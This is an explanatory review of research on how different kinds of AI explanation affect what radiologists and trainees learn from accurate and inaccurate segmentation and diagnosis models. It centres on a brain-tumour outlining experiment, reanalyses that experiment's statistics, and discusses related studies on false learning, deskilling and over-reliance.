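# How AI explanations affect what clinicians learn from strong and weak models

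## Explanations, learning and false learning

Radiologists and other clinicians increasingly use decision support, which is software that suggests a finding, outline or diagnosis for them to accept or reject. It might flag a suspected cancer on a mammogram or a bleed in the brain, or draw an outline around a tumour. Many of these programs add an explanation, which is anything besides the answer that is meant to show why the model produced it or with how much confidence. Clinicians may carry some of what they see on the screen, including the model's mistakes, into later work. Researchers disagree about whether explanations protect clinicians from learning these mistakes or reinforce them.

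Suppose a trainee radiologist has to outline a brain tumour on an MRI scan. Fluid often collects in the tissue around such a tumour, and on some kinds of MRI image this swelling (oedema) appears bright and covers a much larger area than the tumour. On three scans in a row, the software has coloured in both the tumour and a broad band of swollen but tumour-free tissue. The trainee has made a few corrections but mostly accepted the result. On a similar scan with the software switched off, the trainee then outlines the whole bright area.

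The trainee might have drawn the line there anyway. But if the three earlier scans led the trainee to draw it further out, the trainee has learned something false from a weak model. A weak model is one that is wrong often enough on the task to mislead a user who follows it.

### What each kind of explanation shows and leaves out

To suggest an outline of a tumour, the model computes a probability for each pixel of the scan (or voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart) that the tissue there is tumour. The software typically draws the outline where that probability passes a threshold, and the user often sees only the outline. An outline, or the looser box that detection software puts around a suspicious spot, shows where the model places a finding but not why, and it looks equally crisp whether the underlying probabilities were 0.99 or 0.51.

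A confidence map restores the model's probabilities as colours over the scan. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match reality. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of outlining software, explains the standard interpretation. If a well-calibrated model assigns many voxels an 80% probability of tumour, about 80% of them are tumour. Even with perfect calibration, the user learns how many errors to expect but not where they are. Out of 1,000 voxels at 80%, 200 are healthy, and they have the same colour as the 800 that are tumour.

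*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) reports that calibration studies have found outlining networks over-confident, and adds that uncertainty is concentrated at the borders of objects. If the model gets a whole band of swelling wrong, its confidence map may therefore show doubt along the rim and none in the middle. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) describes similar over-confident predictions from a common type of network on brain tumours. It also cites earlier work by Jungo and colleagues, who found that uncertainty could be a poor guide to which voxels were wrong but, when summed over the whole patient, a good predictor that the outline had failed. A single warning for the scan might therefore help a trainee more than a confidence map. Even a good confidence map doesn't show why the model took a patch of tissue for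 tumour.

A saliency heat map colours the regions of an image that most affected the model's answer, so red does not mean a high probability of disease at that spot. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards through the network from the predicted label and estimates how strongly each region contributed to it. Heat maps can expose a model that reaches the right answer for bad reasons. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, describe models for detecting collapsed lung that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlighted the drain would reveal this reliance.

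A heat map does not show the user whether a region's texture, edge or brightness mattered. A worse problem is that clinicians cannot tell by eye how well the map reflects the computation the model performed. Durak and colleagues call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects. A heat map over the lesion is plausible but may not be faithful. In one well-known test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a model's learned parameters step by step and found that several popular methods still produced similar heat maps. Those maps evidently depended more on edges and textures in the picture than on anything the model had learned. Heat maps can also locate lesions poorly. In a mammography study that the review cites, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a test of whether the map's hottest point falls inside the lesion marked by experts,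 and two related methods scored lower.

Example images let the user compare the new case with others. The software may retrieve earlier cases that resemble the new one, or show a prototype, a typical image that the model associates with a diagnosis. Some systems generate a counterfactual, such as the same mammogram with the lump made smaller and smoother until the model would classify it as low-risk. The format suits radiologists because they also reason from remembered cases. But the similarity is based on the model's internal measurements, and the user does not see which features produced it. Similar images also don't show whether they came from patients like the current one.

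A written rationale, usually from a language model, gives reasons in sentences for a suggested diagnosis. Unlike colours, it can name a sign, connect it to a disease and set aside an alternative, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the answer. Durak and colleagues caution that such texts may be rationalisations after the fact, and they want them checked separately for usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image or record, and faithfulness. Reading an explanation does not count as checking the system that generated it, because the explanation is itself another output that somebody has to evaluate, as Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*.

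### Better decisions, over-reliance and learning

Most studies of decision support measure how well clinicians decide while using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the strongest of these studies. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. This benefits patients, but it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would read a month later without the software. A good model also doesn't guarantee better decisions while clinicians are using it. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez also reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

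Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. It usually results from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Over-reliance concerns the decision at hand, and a clinician in a hurry can accept a bad outline one day and still draw a good one unaided the next. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) mentions a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. The students may have learned those errors, or they may have forgotten them by the next case.

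Learning is a lasting change in unaided performance (how well a person does the task without AI) or in the knowledge behind it. Psychologists distinguished learning from momentary performance decades ago. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of that research, concludes that performance during training is often an unreliable sign of lasting change. People can learn without visibly improving at the time, and they can improve during practice but retain little of it.

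Decision support makes the problem worse because the software does part of the work. If a trainee's outlines improve from week to week with a strong model running, the trainee may be getting better at judging where the outline belongs, or may be tracing the model's line more often. Results with the line on the screen can't distinguish the two. Greengrass therefore asks for periodic tests with the AI off, and points out that the effort the AI saves may be what makes a lesson last.

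Measuring what clinicians learned from an AI requires testing them without it, but a single unaided test shows little. To show a change, a researcher needs unaided attempts before and after the exposure, on the same case or a comparable one. To attribute the change to the AI, the researcher also needs a comparison group that worked through the same scans without it, since practice alone can improve clinicians' outlines and fatigue can worsen them. A delayed test also helps, because an effect seen after five minutes may be gone by the next morning.

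### False learning and deskilling

False learning occurs when clinicians learn something wrong from incorrect AI output, which makes their later unaided decisions worse. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it can happen even when the AI is always right. Finding out whether clinicians lose skill this way requires studies that compare them before and after routine AI use. The two problems need different remedies because more practice should help a clinician who is rusty, but one who has learned a wrong rule may keep practising it.

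Medical educators use the term "mis-skilling" for something close to false learning. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, use it to mean adopting errors or bias from AI, and list it alongside deskilling and "never-skilling", the failure to become competent in the first place. Abdulnour and colleagues define mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour, which is slightly broader because it includes bad habits that the clinician already had and the AI confirmed. *AI In Dental Education* includes cases where learners repeat AI errors in their independent reasoning. Greengrass argues that mis-skilling can arise at any stage of a career, wherever a clinician accepts wrong output without checking it.

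A clinician who is out of practice and one who has been misled by the AI may get the same poor score on a single unaided test, but the pattern of their mistakes should help to tell them apart. Greengrass predicts that deskilled clinicians will increasingly confuse similar conditions, often favouring the more familiar one. False learning should produce mistakes that resemble the AI's. For example, lack of practice is a poor explanation if the software kept colouring swelling as tumour and the trainee's unaided outlines now spread into the swelling but into no other healthy tissue.

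### Measuring a change in skill

For outlines, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the drawn outline and the true outline share by the total area that the two cover together:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ (drawn area + true area − area of overlap)

An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the outlines do not overlap. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels and a trainee outlines an area of 120 pixels, of which 80 lie on the tumour. The two areas together cover 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 pixels, with the overlap subtracted so that it isn't counted twice, and the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. Some scans later, the trainee outlines the same tumour again, unaided, with an area of 110 pixels and an overlap of 90. The IoU rises by 0.18 to 90/120, or 0.75. If the trainee had instead outlined 150 pixels with an overlap of 80, the IoU would have fallen to 80/170, or 0.47.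 A fall like this after exposure to a weak model counts as false learning.

The measure is appealing because it gives partial credit. It can show an outline drifting by a few pixels, whereas a yes-or-no diagnosis shows no change until it flips. However, the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. An outline of 125 pixels that contains all of a 100-pixel tumour includes healthy tissue and scores 100/125 = 0.8. An outline of 80 pixels that lies entirely inside the same tumour misses a fifth of the cancer and also scores 0.8 (80/100).

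Accuracy alone may also be an inadequate measure of what a person knows. Hunt (2003), in *The concept of knowledge and how to measure it*, objects to tests that treat a correct answer as knowledge and an incorrect one as its absence. He proposes asking "How sure are you?" with each answer and measuring knowledge by correctness and certainty together. A radiologist who has the border of a tumour wrong but doubts it may ask a colleague, order another image or hold back the report, while one who feels certain will act on the error and do so again with the next patient. The philosopher W. V. Quine used the term "boundary problem" for the question of how certain a belief must be before it counts as knowledge that can guide behaviour.

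Under Hunt's measure, the worst result is for a trainee to become less accurate but more certain. Suppose that two trainees' accuracy drops from 0.57 to 0.47 after they work with a weak model. If one has also become less sure, that trainee is more likely to check their answers, which limits some of the harm, whereas a trainee who has become more sure now holds a false belief with confidence. Researchers therefore can't measure learning by adding gains in certainty to gains in accuracy, because more certainty is good only when the answer is right.

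### Two expectations about explanations

The hope is that explanations let users spot errors. A heat map that highlights a chest drain, or a confidence map that shows low confidence across the swelling, gives the trainee a reason to look again. Durak and colleagues list error detection among the main reasons for having explanations, and say that a model which reaches the right answer from the wrong part of the image should be treated with suspicion. Explanations are also hoped to help trainees learn. A trainee who notices that the software has confused swelling with tumour, and works out why, can learn a little about telling them apart. Research on teaching supports this hope, since people who receive an explanation with a new method tend to apply it to new problems more easily.

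The opposite expectation is that explanations make errors more convincing. In the same review, Durak and colleagues acknowledge that explanations sometimes strengthen misplaced trust, and that a persuasive picture may add to the danger. Greengrass makes a similar point about confidence displays, which may offer only reassurance when they ignore missing data or the model's instability. This argument also extends to learning, because a wrong outline with a reason attached gives the trainee a rule, which is easier to remember and apply to the next scan than a single wrong outline without one.

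The effect of an explanation depends largely on whether it looks wrong when the answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with text and image explanations, found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong. A faulty explanation beside correct advice did harm. A correct explanation beside wrong advice, such as an accurate description of a scan followed by the wrong diagnosis, also did harm because it led people to agree with the error. Both expectations can therefore be right, for different explanations or for the same explanation on different patients.

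Asking clinicians which explanations help them will not show which ones do. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy on chest radiographs and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect. Studies of decisions made with the AI's advice on screen also don't show what clinicians learn. To find that out, researchers have to give some clinicians a strong model and others a weak one, show explanations to half of each group, and then test everyone without the AI. One radiology experiment, on brain tumours, has done this.

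## The radiology experiment that measured learning from a strong and a weak model

Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 42 physicians in German radiology departments outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Half worked with a strong model and half with a weak one, and about half of each group also saw an explanation. A few minutes later, with the AI off, physicians who had used the weak model without an explanation drew much worse outlines than before, while those who had used it with an explanation drew slightly better ones.

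This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that explanations can prevent false learning. The paper won the best paper award at a large information systems conference, ahead of more than 1,300 others, according to *Evaluating Brain Tumours with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a news item from TU Darmstadt, the lead researchers' university. But the experiment was small and short, and some of its published statistics contradict each other, so it takes some work to tell how much of the result holds.

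### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted a task in which skill can improve or worsen by degrees. Similar experiments with AI advice in radiology had scored each diagnosis only as right or wrong. Radiologists the team interviewed beforehand recommended outlining brain tumours, which novices find particularly hard.

Two thirds of the scans showed high-grade gliomas, which are aggressive brain tumours, on a type of MRI called FLAIR. On these images bright oedema can hide the tumour, as it did for the trainee in the earlier example. The other scans showed low-grade gliomas on a different type of image. All the scans came from BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain scans with hand-drawn outlines that experienced neuroradiologists had approved. The researchers treated these outlines as correct.

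In each round of the experiment, the physician outlined a reference scan unaided, then three similar scans with the AI's suggestion available, and then the reference scan again, unaided. The researchers and an experienced radiologist chose the similar scans by grouping cases that called for the same considerations. The physician could scroll through the whole scan but drew on a single slice, which the researchers had picked in advance. The AI's suggestion appeared over the image as a semi-transparent layer that the physician could switch on and off.

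The physicians also rated their confidence in their outlines on a five-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". Following Hunt's proposal to measure certainty along with correctness, the researchers treated the change in IoU between the first and last outline of the reference scan and the change in confidence as signs of learning. Each physician drew fifteen outlines over three rounds, and everyone saw the same scans. A round took just under seven minutes on average, and the session, including interviews before and after, took 20 to 40 minutes.

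The researchers set the accuracy of the AI's suggestions. The strong model correctly identified more than 90% of the tumour area. They reduced the weak model's accuracy to below 50%, so that it missed large parts of the tumour and coloured large parts of the healthy tissue as tumour. They randomly assigned each physician to one of four versions for all three rounds.

In the two plain versions, a single colour covered everything the model classified as tumour. The two explained versions had a three-colour confidence map. Red meant high confidence that the tissue was tumour, green meant high confidence that it was healthy, and yellow meant low confidence either way. A number above the scan showed the model's average confidence across the pixels it had classified as tumour. The experiment tested only this kind of explanation, so its results may not apply to saliency heat maps or written rationales.

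The explanations followed a design guide from *Bringing Machine Learning Systems into Clinical Practice* (2023). Pumplun, Peters and colleagues developed the guide through a survey of 57 physicians and detailed walk-throughs with six radiologists. In their final experiment, 45 radiologists found a system with such explanations easier to understand and less effort to use than one without. The experiment measured the radiologists' impressions of the software but did not test whether they learned anything from it.

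Of the 42 physicians who took part, 18 had less than a year of clinical experience, 16 had one to three years, and 8 had more. The researchers preferred novices because they make more errors, have more to learn and will probably work with AI for decades. The sample is large for the field. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations on clinicians and other users, and found that a typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. However, the 42 physicians were split into four groups, so each group had only ten or eleven.

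### Changes in accuracy and confidence

The table shows the average change between the first and the last outline of the reference scan.

| Version of the AI | Physicians (rounds) | Change in IoU | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, plain | 11 (33) | +0.14 | +0.61 |
| Strong, explained | 10 (30) | +0.27 | +1.30 |
| Weak, plain | 10 (30) | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Weak, explained | 11 (33) | +0.08 | +0.27 |

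A fall of 0.22 in IoU is large. If a physician's outline contains all of a 100-pixel tumour and has an IoU of 0.70, it covers about 143 pixels, of which 43 are healthy. At an IoU of 0.48, an outline that contains the whole tumour covers about 208 pixels, of which 108 are healthy.

With the strong model, the group that saw explanations gained 0.13 more IoU than the group that did not, and with the weak model the difference was 0.31. Confidence followed the same pattern, with differences of 0.69 points for the strong model and 1.37 for the weak one. The researchers had predicted that explanations would reduce false learning from the weak model, but they were surprised that the group that saw its explanations improved slightly. The result also goes against the worry that explanations make errors more convincing. If the colours had done so, the group that saw them with the weak model should have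 done worse than the group that did not.

The strong plain group gained 0.06 more than the weak explained group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.14, so the strong model's true advantage could be as large as the whole gain in the strong plain group. The data therefore don't establish Ellenrieder and colleagues' further conclusion that a weak model with explanations produces the same learning as a more accurate model without them.

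The researchers also suggest that better explanations may do more for learning than further improvements in accuracy. But the largest effect of accuracy in their experiment, a difference of 0.36 between the weak plain and strong plain groups, was bigger than any effect of explanations. No group used a model more accurate than the strong one, so the experiment cannot show how a further improvement would have affected learning.

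Less experienced physicians changed more. The researchers divided the rounds by the physicians' self-rated experience with brain tumours and compared the size of the changes, ignoring direction. Confidence changed by an average of 1.06 points among the less experienced and 0.73 among the more experienced. IoU changed by 0.20 and 0.16 respectively, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). This suggests that an AI can influence novices more easily, for better or worse. We can't tell from this comparison whether explanations protect novices as well as they protect experienced colleagues, because it counts gains and losses alike and combines all four versions of the AI.

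### What the physicians said while they worked

The physicians talked through their reasoning as they drew, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. All the physicians said they had taken the AI's advice into account. Those with explanations could correctly describe the colours and the confidence figure and explain how they had used them. Several of them had tried to work out why the model's confidence was low.

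One physician with experience of brain tumours, who was using the weak model with explanations, had trouble seeing where a tumour ended and noticed that "the AI is also uncertain here". The model had coloured large areas of oedema around the tumour's core yellow. The physician thought the model's uncertainty made sense but knew that oedema is not part of the tumour, and decided to leave the area out even though the model had not coloured it green.

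The yellow drew the physician's attention to the right place, as an explanation is supposed to. But the physician used existing knowledge to make the correction. A novice who did not know that oedema should stay outside the outline might not have known which way to move the line, even after looking at the same yellow area. It would help to know whether the gain in the group that saw the weak model's explanations came mainly from its more experienced members.

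Other physicians felt that they had learned something but struggled to say what. One found progress harder to name than when learning vocabulary, but eventually said they had become better at telling healthy from diseased tissue. Another, who had used the strong model with explanations, said that it had refreshed blurred knowledge. These remarks make it plausible that the explanations changed how physicians thought about the scans. But the procedure may also have contributed, since people who have to talk about what they see may study the colours more closely than they would during a busy shift.

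### What practice and memory could explain

Every group had AI support, so the experiment cannot show how much the physicians would have changed without it. They outlined the reference scan twice, with three similar scans in between, which gave them practice but may also have tired them. The data don't show which effect was larger. If practice alone adds 0.10 to the IoU, the strong plain model contributed only 0.04 of its group's gain, and the weak explained model lowered its group's IoU by 0.02. If tiredness would have lowered the IoU by 0.05, the weak explained model raised it by 0.13.

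The abstract's claim that radiologists learned from the weak model's errors is therefore unproven. The group given the weak model with explanations improved, but nobody knows whether the errors contributed. The researchers write more cautiously in the discussion that some radiologists gained, and TU Darmstadt also refers to "some physicians".

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed an experiment on false beliefs about psychology. The untreated group had a neutral conversation with an AI that corrected nothing, but their belief fell by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale over the following two months.

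Comparisons between the groups are much safer, because all four had the same amount of practice on the same scans. Practice and tiredness cannot easily explain why the weak plain group ended up 0.31 below the weak explained group. They also cannot explain why the weak plain group got worse while the other three improved. If anything, practice would have hidden part of the decline.

The final test has a different weakness because the physicians had already outlined the same scan. If the five outlines in a round took about equally long, the physicians did only about four minutes of work between their first and second attempts. A physician could remember the first outline and move it inwards or outwards, without having learned a rule that would help on another patient. The experiment also had no test on a later day, so it measured only very short-term performance. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues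 say the same of a mathematics experiment in which students sat an exam minutes after practising with an AI.

The design does include a partial test on new scans. Each physician began the second round by outlining a new reference scan unaided, after working through three scans with the AI. If the weak plain model had taught its users something false about tumours in general, they should have started the second and third rounds with worse outlines than the other groups. The published results give only the changes within rounds, averaged over all three, so this comparison has yet to be made.

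The damage seems not to have carried over completely from one round to the next. The weak plain group's IoU fell by an average of 0.22 per round, so if each loss had carried over in full, the total after three rounds would have been 0.66. IoU cannot fall below 0, and novices outlining difficult tumours probably didn't start with scores that high. At least part of the fall must then have been specific to the scan or have faded before the next round. This is not surprising, since one of the rounds used a different kind of tumour and image, but it makes it harder to call the fall learning in the sense of a lasting change.

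### Which numbers hold up

The researchers analysed the 126 rounds as if each came from a different person, but each physician contributed three. Rounds by the same person are likely to resemble each other, since a physician who trusts the AI readily will probably do so every time. Three rounds from one physician therefore contain less information than three rounds from different physicians, and treating them as separate makes the results look more certain than they are.

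In the worst case, all three rounds by one physician show exactly the same change, so the experiment has only 42 independent observations and the standard errors grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two weak groups then widens from [0.22, 0.39] to roughly [0.15, 0.46], which is still far from zero. The interval for the difference between the two strong groups widens from [0.04, 0.22] to roughly [−0.02, 0.28], which includes zero. The true correction lies somewhere between no correction and this worst case. So the benefit of explaining the weak model is statistically secure for these scans, while the extra benefit of explaining the strong model is likely but less certain.

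The physicians also saw only three reference scans, so even a perfect analysis of the 42 people could not show whether three other scans would have produced effects of the same size.

A different problem affects the weak explained group, where the published figures do not fit together. The test that the researchers used expresses a mean change in units of its standard error:

t = mean change ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of rounds)

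The paper reports a mean IoU of 0.08 for this group, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over 33 rounds. These figures give a t of about 2.6, but the paper reports 4.74, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

The comparison of all four groups helps identify the misprint. The researchers report an F statistic of 76.7, which measures how large the differences between the groups are relative to the variation within them. If the standard deviation in the weak explained group were 0.18, F would be only about 56. If it were 0.10, F would be about 76 and t would be close to the reported 4.74. The standard deviation is therefore the most likely misprint, and the group's gain is probably as clear as the researchers thought. The gain would narrowly pass the usual significance threshold even if each physician counted as a single observation. Correcting the statistics cannot show what caused the gain.

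The confidence figures for the same group are also inconsistent. The researchers report a mean of 0.27, a standard deviation of 0.11, a t of 2.50 and a p-value of 0.09. A standard deviation of 0.11 would give a t of about 14, and a t of 2.50 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. If 0.11 is actually the standard error, that would explain all of these figures except the p-value, since 0.27 divided by 0.11 is about 2.5. The four-group comparison of confidence also fits this reading. The rise in confidence would then be significant by the researchers' own standard, although they described it as only marginally significant. Unlike the gain in IoU, it would no longer be significant if each physician counted once.

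Two of the counts don't add up either. The abstract gives 690 outlines, and TU Darmstadt repeats this number, but the methods section gives 630, which matches 42 physicians with 15 outlines each. A total of 690 would require 46 physicians. The methods section mentions no exclusions, so the higher number may be a mistake. If the researchers did drop four people, that could matter in groups of ten or eleven. The analysis of experience assigns 58 rounds to the more experienced physicians and 68 to the less experienced. Both numbers should be multiples of three, because every physician completed three rounds and gave the experience rating before the first.

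None of these discrepancies reverses a result. The weak plain group declined and the weak explained group did not, and that difference is too large for a misprinted standard deviation to matter. But the exact figures for the weak explained group remain uncertain until someone recalculates them from the original data.

### False belief or confusion

The fall in the weak plain group counts as false learning. But the physicians also became much less certain, losing 1.10 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart, so this doesn't look like the most dangerous kind, in which people grow more certain as they become less accurate.

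The drop in confidence fits better with physicians becoming unsure where a tumour ends than with their adopting the weak model's idea of it. If they had adopted that idea, they should have been at least as confident in their last outline as in their first. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, since users of the strong models rated the AI higher than users of the weak ones did. But without a confidence map, they had little way to tell which parts of the suggestion to distrust, and they may have begun to doubt their own judgement too.

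The way the researchers weakened the model may have encouraged this. The weakened model missed large areas of tumour and also coloured large areas of healthy tissue, so its mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn. In the earlier example, the software always made the same mistake of including the swelling, and a trainee can pick up a consistent error like that without ever feeling confused. If this reasoning is right, the experiment shows how an erratic model affects novices, and a model with one consistent bias could leave them wrong and confident.

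The saved outlines could help distinguish confusion from false belief, which the IoU alone cannot do. Mistakes the physicians learned from the model should resemble the model's own, whereas mere confusion should have produced more scattered mistakes.

The difference matters for patients because doubt may keep a physician from acting on a bad outline, but a physician who has lost confidence in their own ability to read images may rely more on the AI the next time it is on.

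### Where the weak model's map showed doubt

The explanation's protective effect probably depended on which parts of the scan were yellow. Where oedema is wrongly coloured, yellow warns the physician about that area, while red signals high confidence in the mistake.

Ellenrieder and colleagues define the three colours and report the weak model's accuracy, but they do not describe how its colours related to its errors. The only direct clue comes from the physician who noticed large yellow areas over the oedema, which suggests that the colours marked the model's uncertainty in a useful place on at least one scan. If that was typical, the colours shown to the weak explained group were a good indication of where the model was wrong.

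In that case, the two weak-model groups also received different advice. The plain version showed everything the model classified as tumour in one colour. In the explained version, a physician could treat only the red area as the model's real suggestion and ignore the yellow, which might have left an outline much closer to the truth. The 0.31 difference would then come partly from better advice and only partly from a better understanding of the same advice.

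Real weak models may not offer this help. Outlining networks tend to be over-confident, so one that mislabels a whole band of swelling as tumour may colour nearly all of it red. The experiment did not include a weak model with such a misleading map.

Physicians could also have relied on the average confidence figure above the scan. If it was visibly low for the weak model, they could have discounted the entire suggestion without studying the map. The map and the figure always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A single number is easier to produce and quicker to read than a coloured map, so it would be useful to know whether the number alone would have been enough.

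The closest follow-up is less encouraging about confidence information. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) had medical students make simulated diagnoses with AI advice and then work unaided. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and focused on 30 of the unaided cases, in which the right answer depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion. Students who had received only advice got 48.0% of these cases right, and students who had also received confidence information got 46.2%. A third group, which had found out after every case whether they and the AI were correct, got 55.8%.

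Confidence information therefore brought no visible benefit. But with only 70 students in the advice group and 94 in the confidence group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a few percentage points in either direction. The correct answer was also "positive" in all 30 cases, so a student could score well on them just by saying "positive" more often. Over all 70 unaided cases, the three groups scored almost the same, between 65.3% and 66.3%.

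This was not a replication of the radiology experiment, because the students gave yes-or-no diagnoses and the researchers varied how they presented the AI's advice, not how accurate it was. A confidence map also shows users which part of an answer to doubt, which information about the whole answer cannot do. Still, the result makes it less likely that any display of confidence will help people learn. A proper replication would need to add a group without AI, test the physicians on new scans some days later, and include a weak model whose map is red where it is wrong.

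### The argument for adopting explained systems earlier

Developers often lack the data to make a medical model accurate enough before release, and they can collect data from real use only after hospitals adopt it. Ellenrieder and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They argue from their results that, because explanations reduce the risk of false learning, hospitals could in some cases adopt a system that provides them while it is still fairly weak and let its accuracy improve over time. They add that explanations may influence adoption more than accuracy does.

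The researchers acknowledge that they chose difficult tumours and that the physicians worked from the scans alone, without meeting the patients or seeing their medical histories. They defend the results by pointing out that all groups saw the same cases. This is a good defence of the comparison between groups, but it gives little indication of how large the effects would be in ordinary practice, where many tumours are easier to see and physicians have other information to check the AI against.

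The early-adoption argument has a larger gap, which concerns the patients physicians treat while the model is still weak. The experiment measured learning by having physicians outline a reference scan without AI. In each round, they also drew three outlines with the AI's suggestion available, but the published results do not include the accuracy of those outlines. A hospital that adopts a weak model needs this information because the outlines drawn with AI determine its patients' treatment. Even a physician who learns nothing false from the model might accept too many of its mistakes while using it.

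*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes another experiment with radiologists, and its overall result is encouraging. Radiologists who saw explanations followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those who didn't. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without explanations. This trade-off is good when the model is accurate, because there are many correct predictions to follow and few wrong ones to catch. It gets worse as the model gets weaker, and the early-adoption argument is about weak models.

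Explanations would probably speed up adoption, as the researchers claim. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists from eight British institutions staged lung cancers with a simulated AI and rated how likely they would be to adopt it. They were more willing to adopt it with any of the three types of explanation than without one. But willingness to adopt a model is a poor safeguard if it rises whether or not the explanations expose the model's errors.

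An early model trained on limited data may also give the least reliable confidence estimates. Before relying on its map to protect trainees, a hospital would have to compare the colours with expert outlines for its own patients and measure how much of the wrongly coloured tissue was yellow.

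## Whether clinicians keep or lose skill when the AI is taken away

The brain tumour experiment tested physicians minutes after they had used the AI, on scans they had already outlined. Other medical studies have tested people on new cases or followed them for months or years. None of these studies compared AI output with and without explanations, so they can't show whether explanations help. They do give some idea of how much clinicians learn from decision support, which is often too little to detect.

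### A ten-point gain that disappeared with the tool

In one experiment, eight radiology residents looked for five abnormalities, including collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and lung nodules, on 500 chest X-rays. All eight first read 150 X-rays unaided. The researchers then split them into two groups with similar skill and experience and gave both the same 200 X-rays. One group used detection software as a second reader, checking its findings after reading each image themselves. All eight then read another 150 X-rays without the software.

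Residents using the software found 53% of the abnormalities, compared with 43% for those without it, and raised fewer false alarms. After the software was turned off, the group that had used it found 44% and the other group found 46%, and both raised false alarms equally often.

The residents therefore performed better with the tool but showed no sign of having learned from it, or of false learning. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss of skill. In the last part, each group of four residents had 696 chances to find an abnormality, and the groups' totals differed by only eight. If every chance counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +4 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because so few people took part. Even so, the residents probably did not keep the whole ten-point gain.

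### Residents who resisted large errors

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, also studied eight radiology residents, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, scoring each of six lung regions from 0 to 3 for a total of up to 18. They rated 50 without AI, 50 with AI advice they could open by clicking a button, and 50 with the advice always on screen. The advice consisted of the model's scores, its confidence in each and an explanation map, so no resident saw the scores alone.

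The residents called up the AI for 70% of the X-rays where they had the choice. With AI, their ratings came closer to the experts' consensus. Agreement among the residents also rose, from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with the advice always on screen, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Savardi and colleagues also examined how the residents' errors changed as the model's errors grew. Five expert radiologists had agreed to accept errors of up to 2 points in the total score. When the model's error was somewhat larger than that, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the model's. Beyond 3 points, the third-year residents' errors levelled off and the first-year residents' errors shrank. The residents apparently accepted the model's moderate errors but noticed the large ones.

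The researchers call this resilience, but the residents were still off by an average of about 2.8 points on the X-rays with the largest AI errors, more than the experts considered acceptable. The AI may not have caused all of that error, since an X-ray that a model rates wrongly can also be hard for a person to rate. No resident rated the same X-rays without AI, so we can't tell how much the advice contributed.

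Despite its title, the study by Savardi and colleagues measured over-reliance, not deskilling. They report no test of the residents after the AI was removed. A resident who rejected a bad score may have learned something about pneumonia, or may only have seen that this score was absurd.

In a questionnaire, most of the residents said they had looked mainly at the model's scores and confidence values, and only one had looked mainly at the explanation map. Yet on average they gave the maps 5 out of 7 for helping to build trust. An explanation can apparently make people trust a model more even if they look mainly at something else.

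### Training trials with and without a lasting benefit

The residents in those two experiments used software built for clinical work. Using AI specifically for training has sometimes produced better results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast lesions on ultrasound. After training, residents who had studied on their own scored 38 out of 100, those who had trained with diagnostic software 52, and those taught in person by an expert 54. The groups averaged only four residents each, and Li and colleagues don't mention whether the software was off during the final test.

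They also describe a larger, 18-month trial on thyroid nodules. Residents trained with AI diagnosed the nodules more accurately than residents with conventional training. So did a group that received specialist training without AI.

Other gains reported as educational may not involve any learning. RADHawk, a program that recommends relevant knowledge to trainees as they report cases, cut the time per case by 162 seconds and raised graded accuracy by 14%. Li and colleagues point out that the trainees still had the program during the test, so nobody knows what they would have retained without it.

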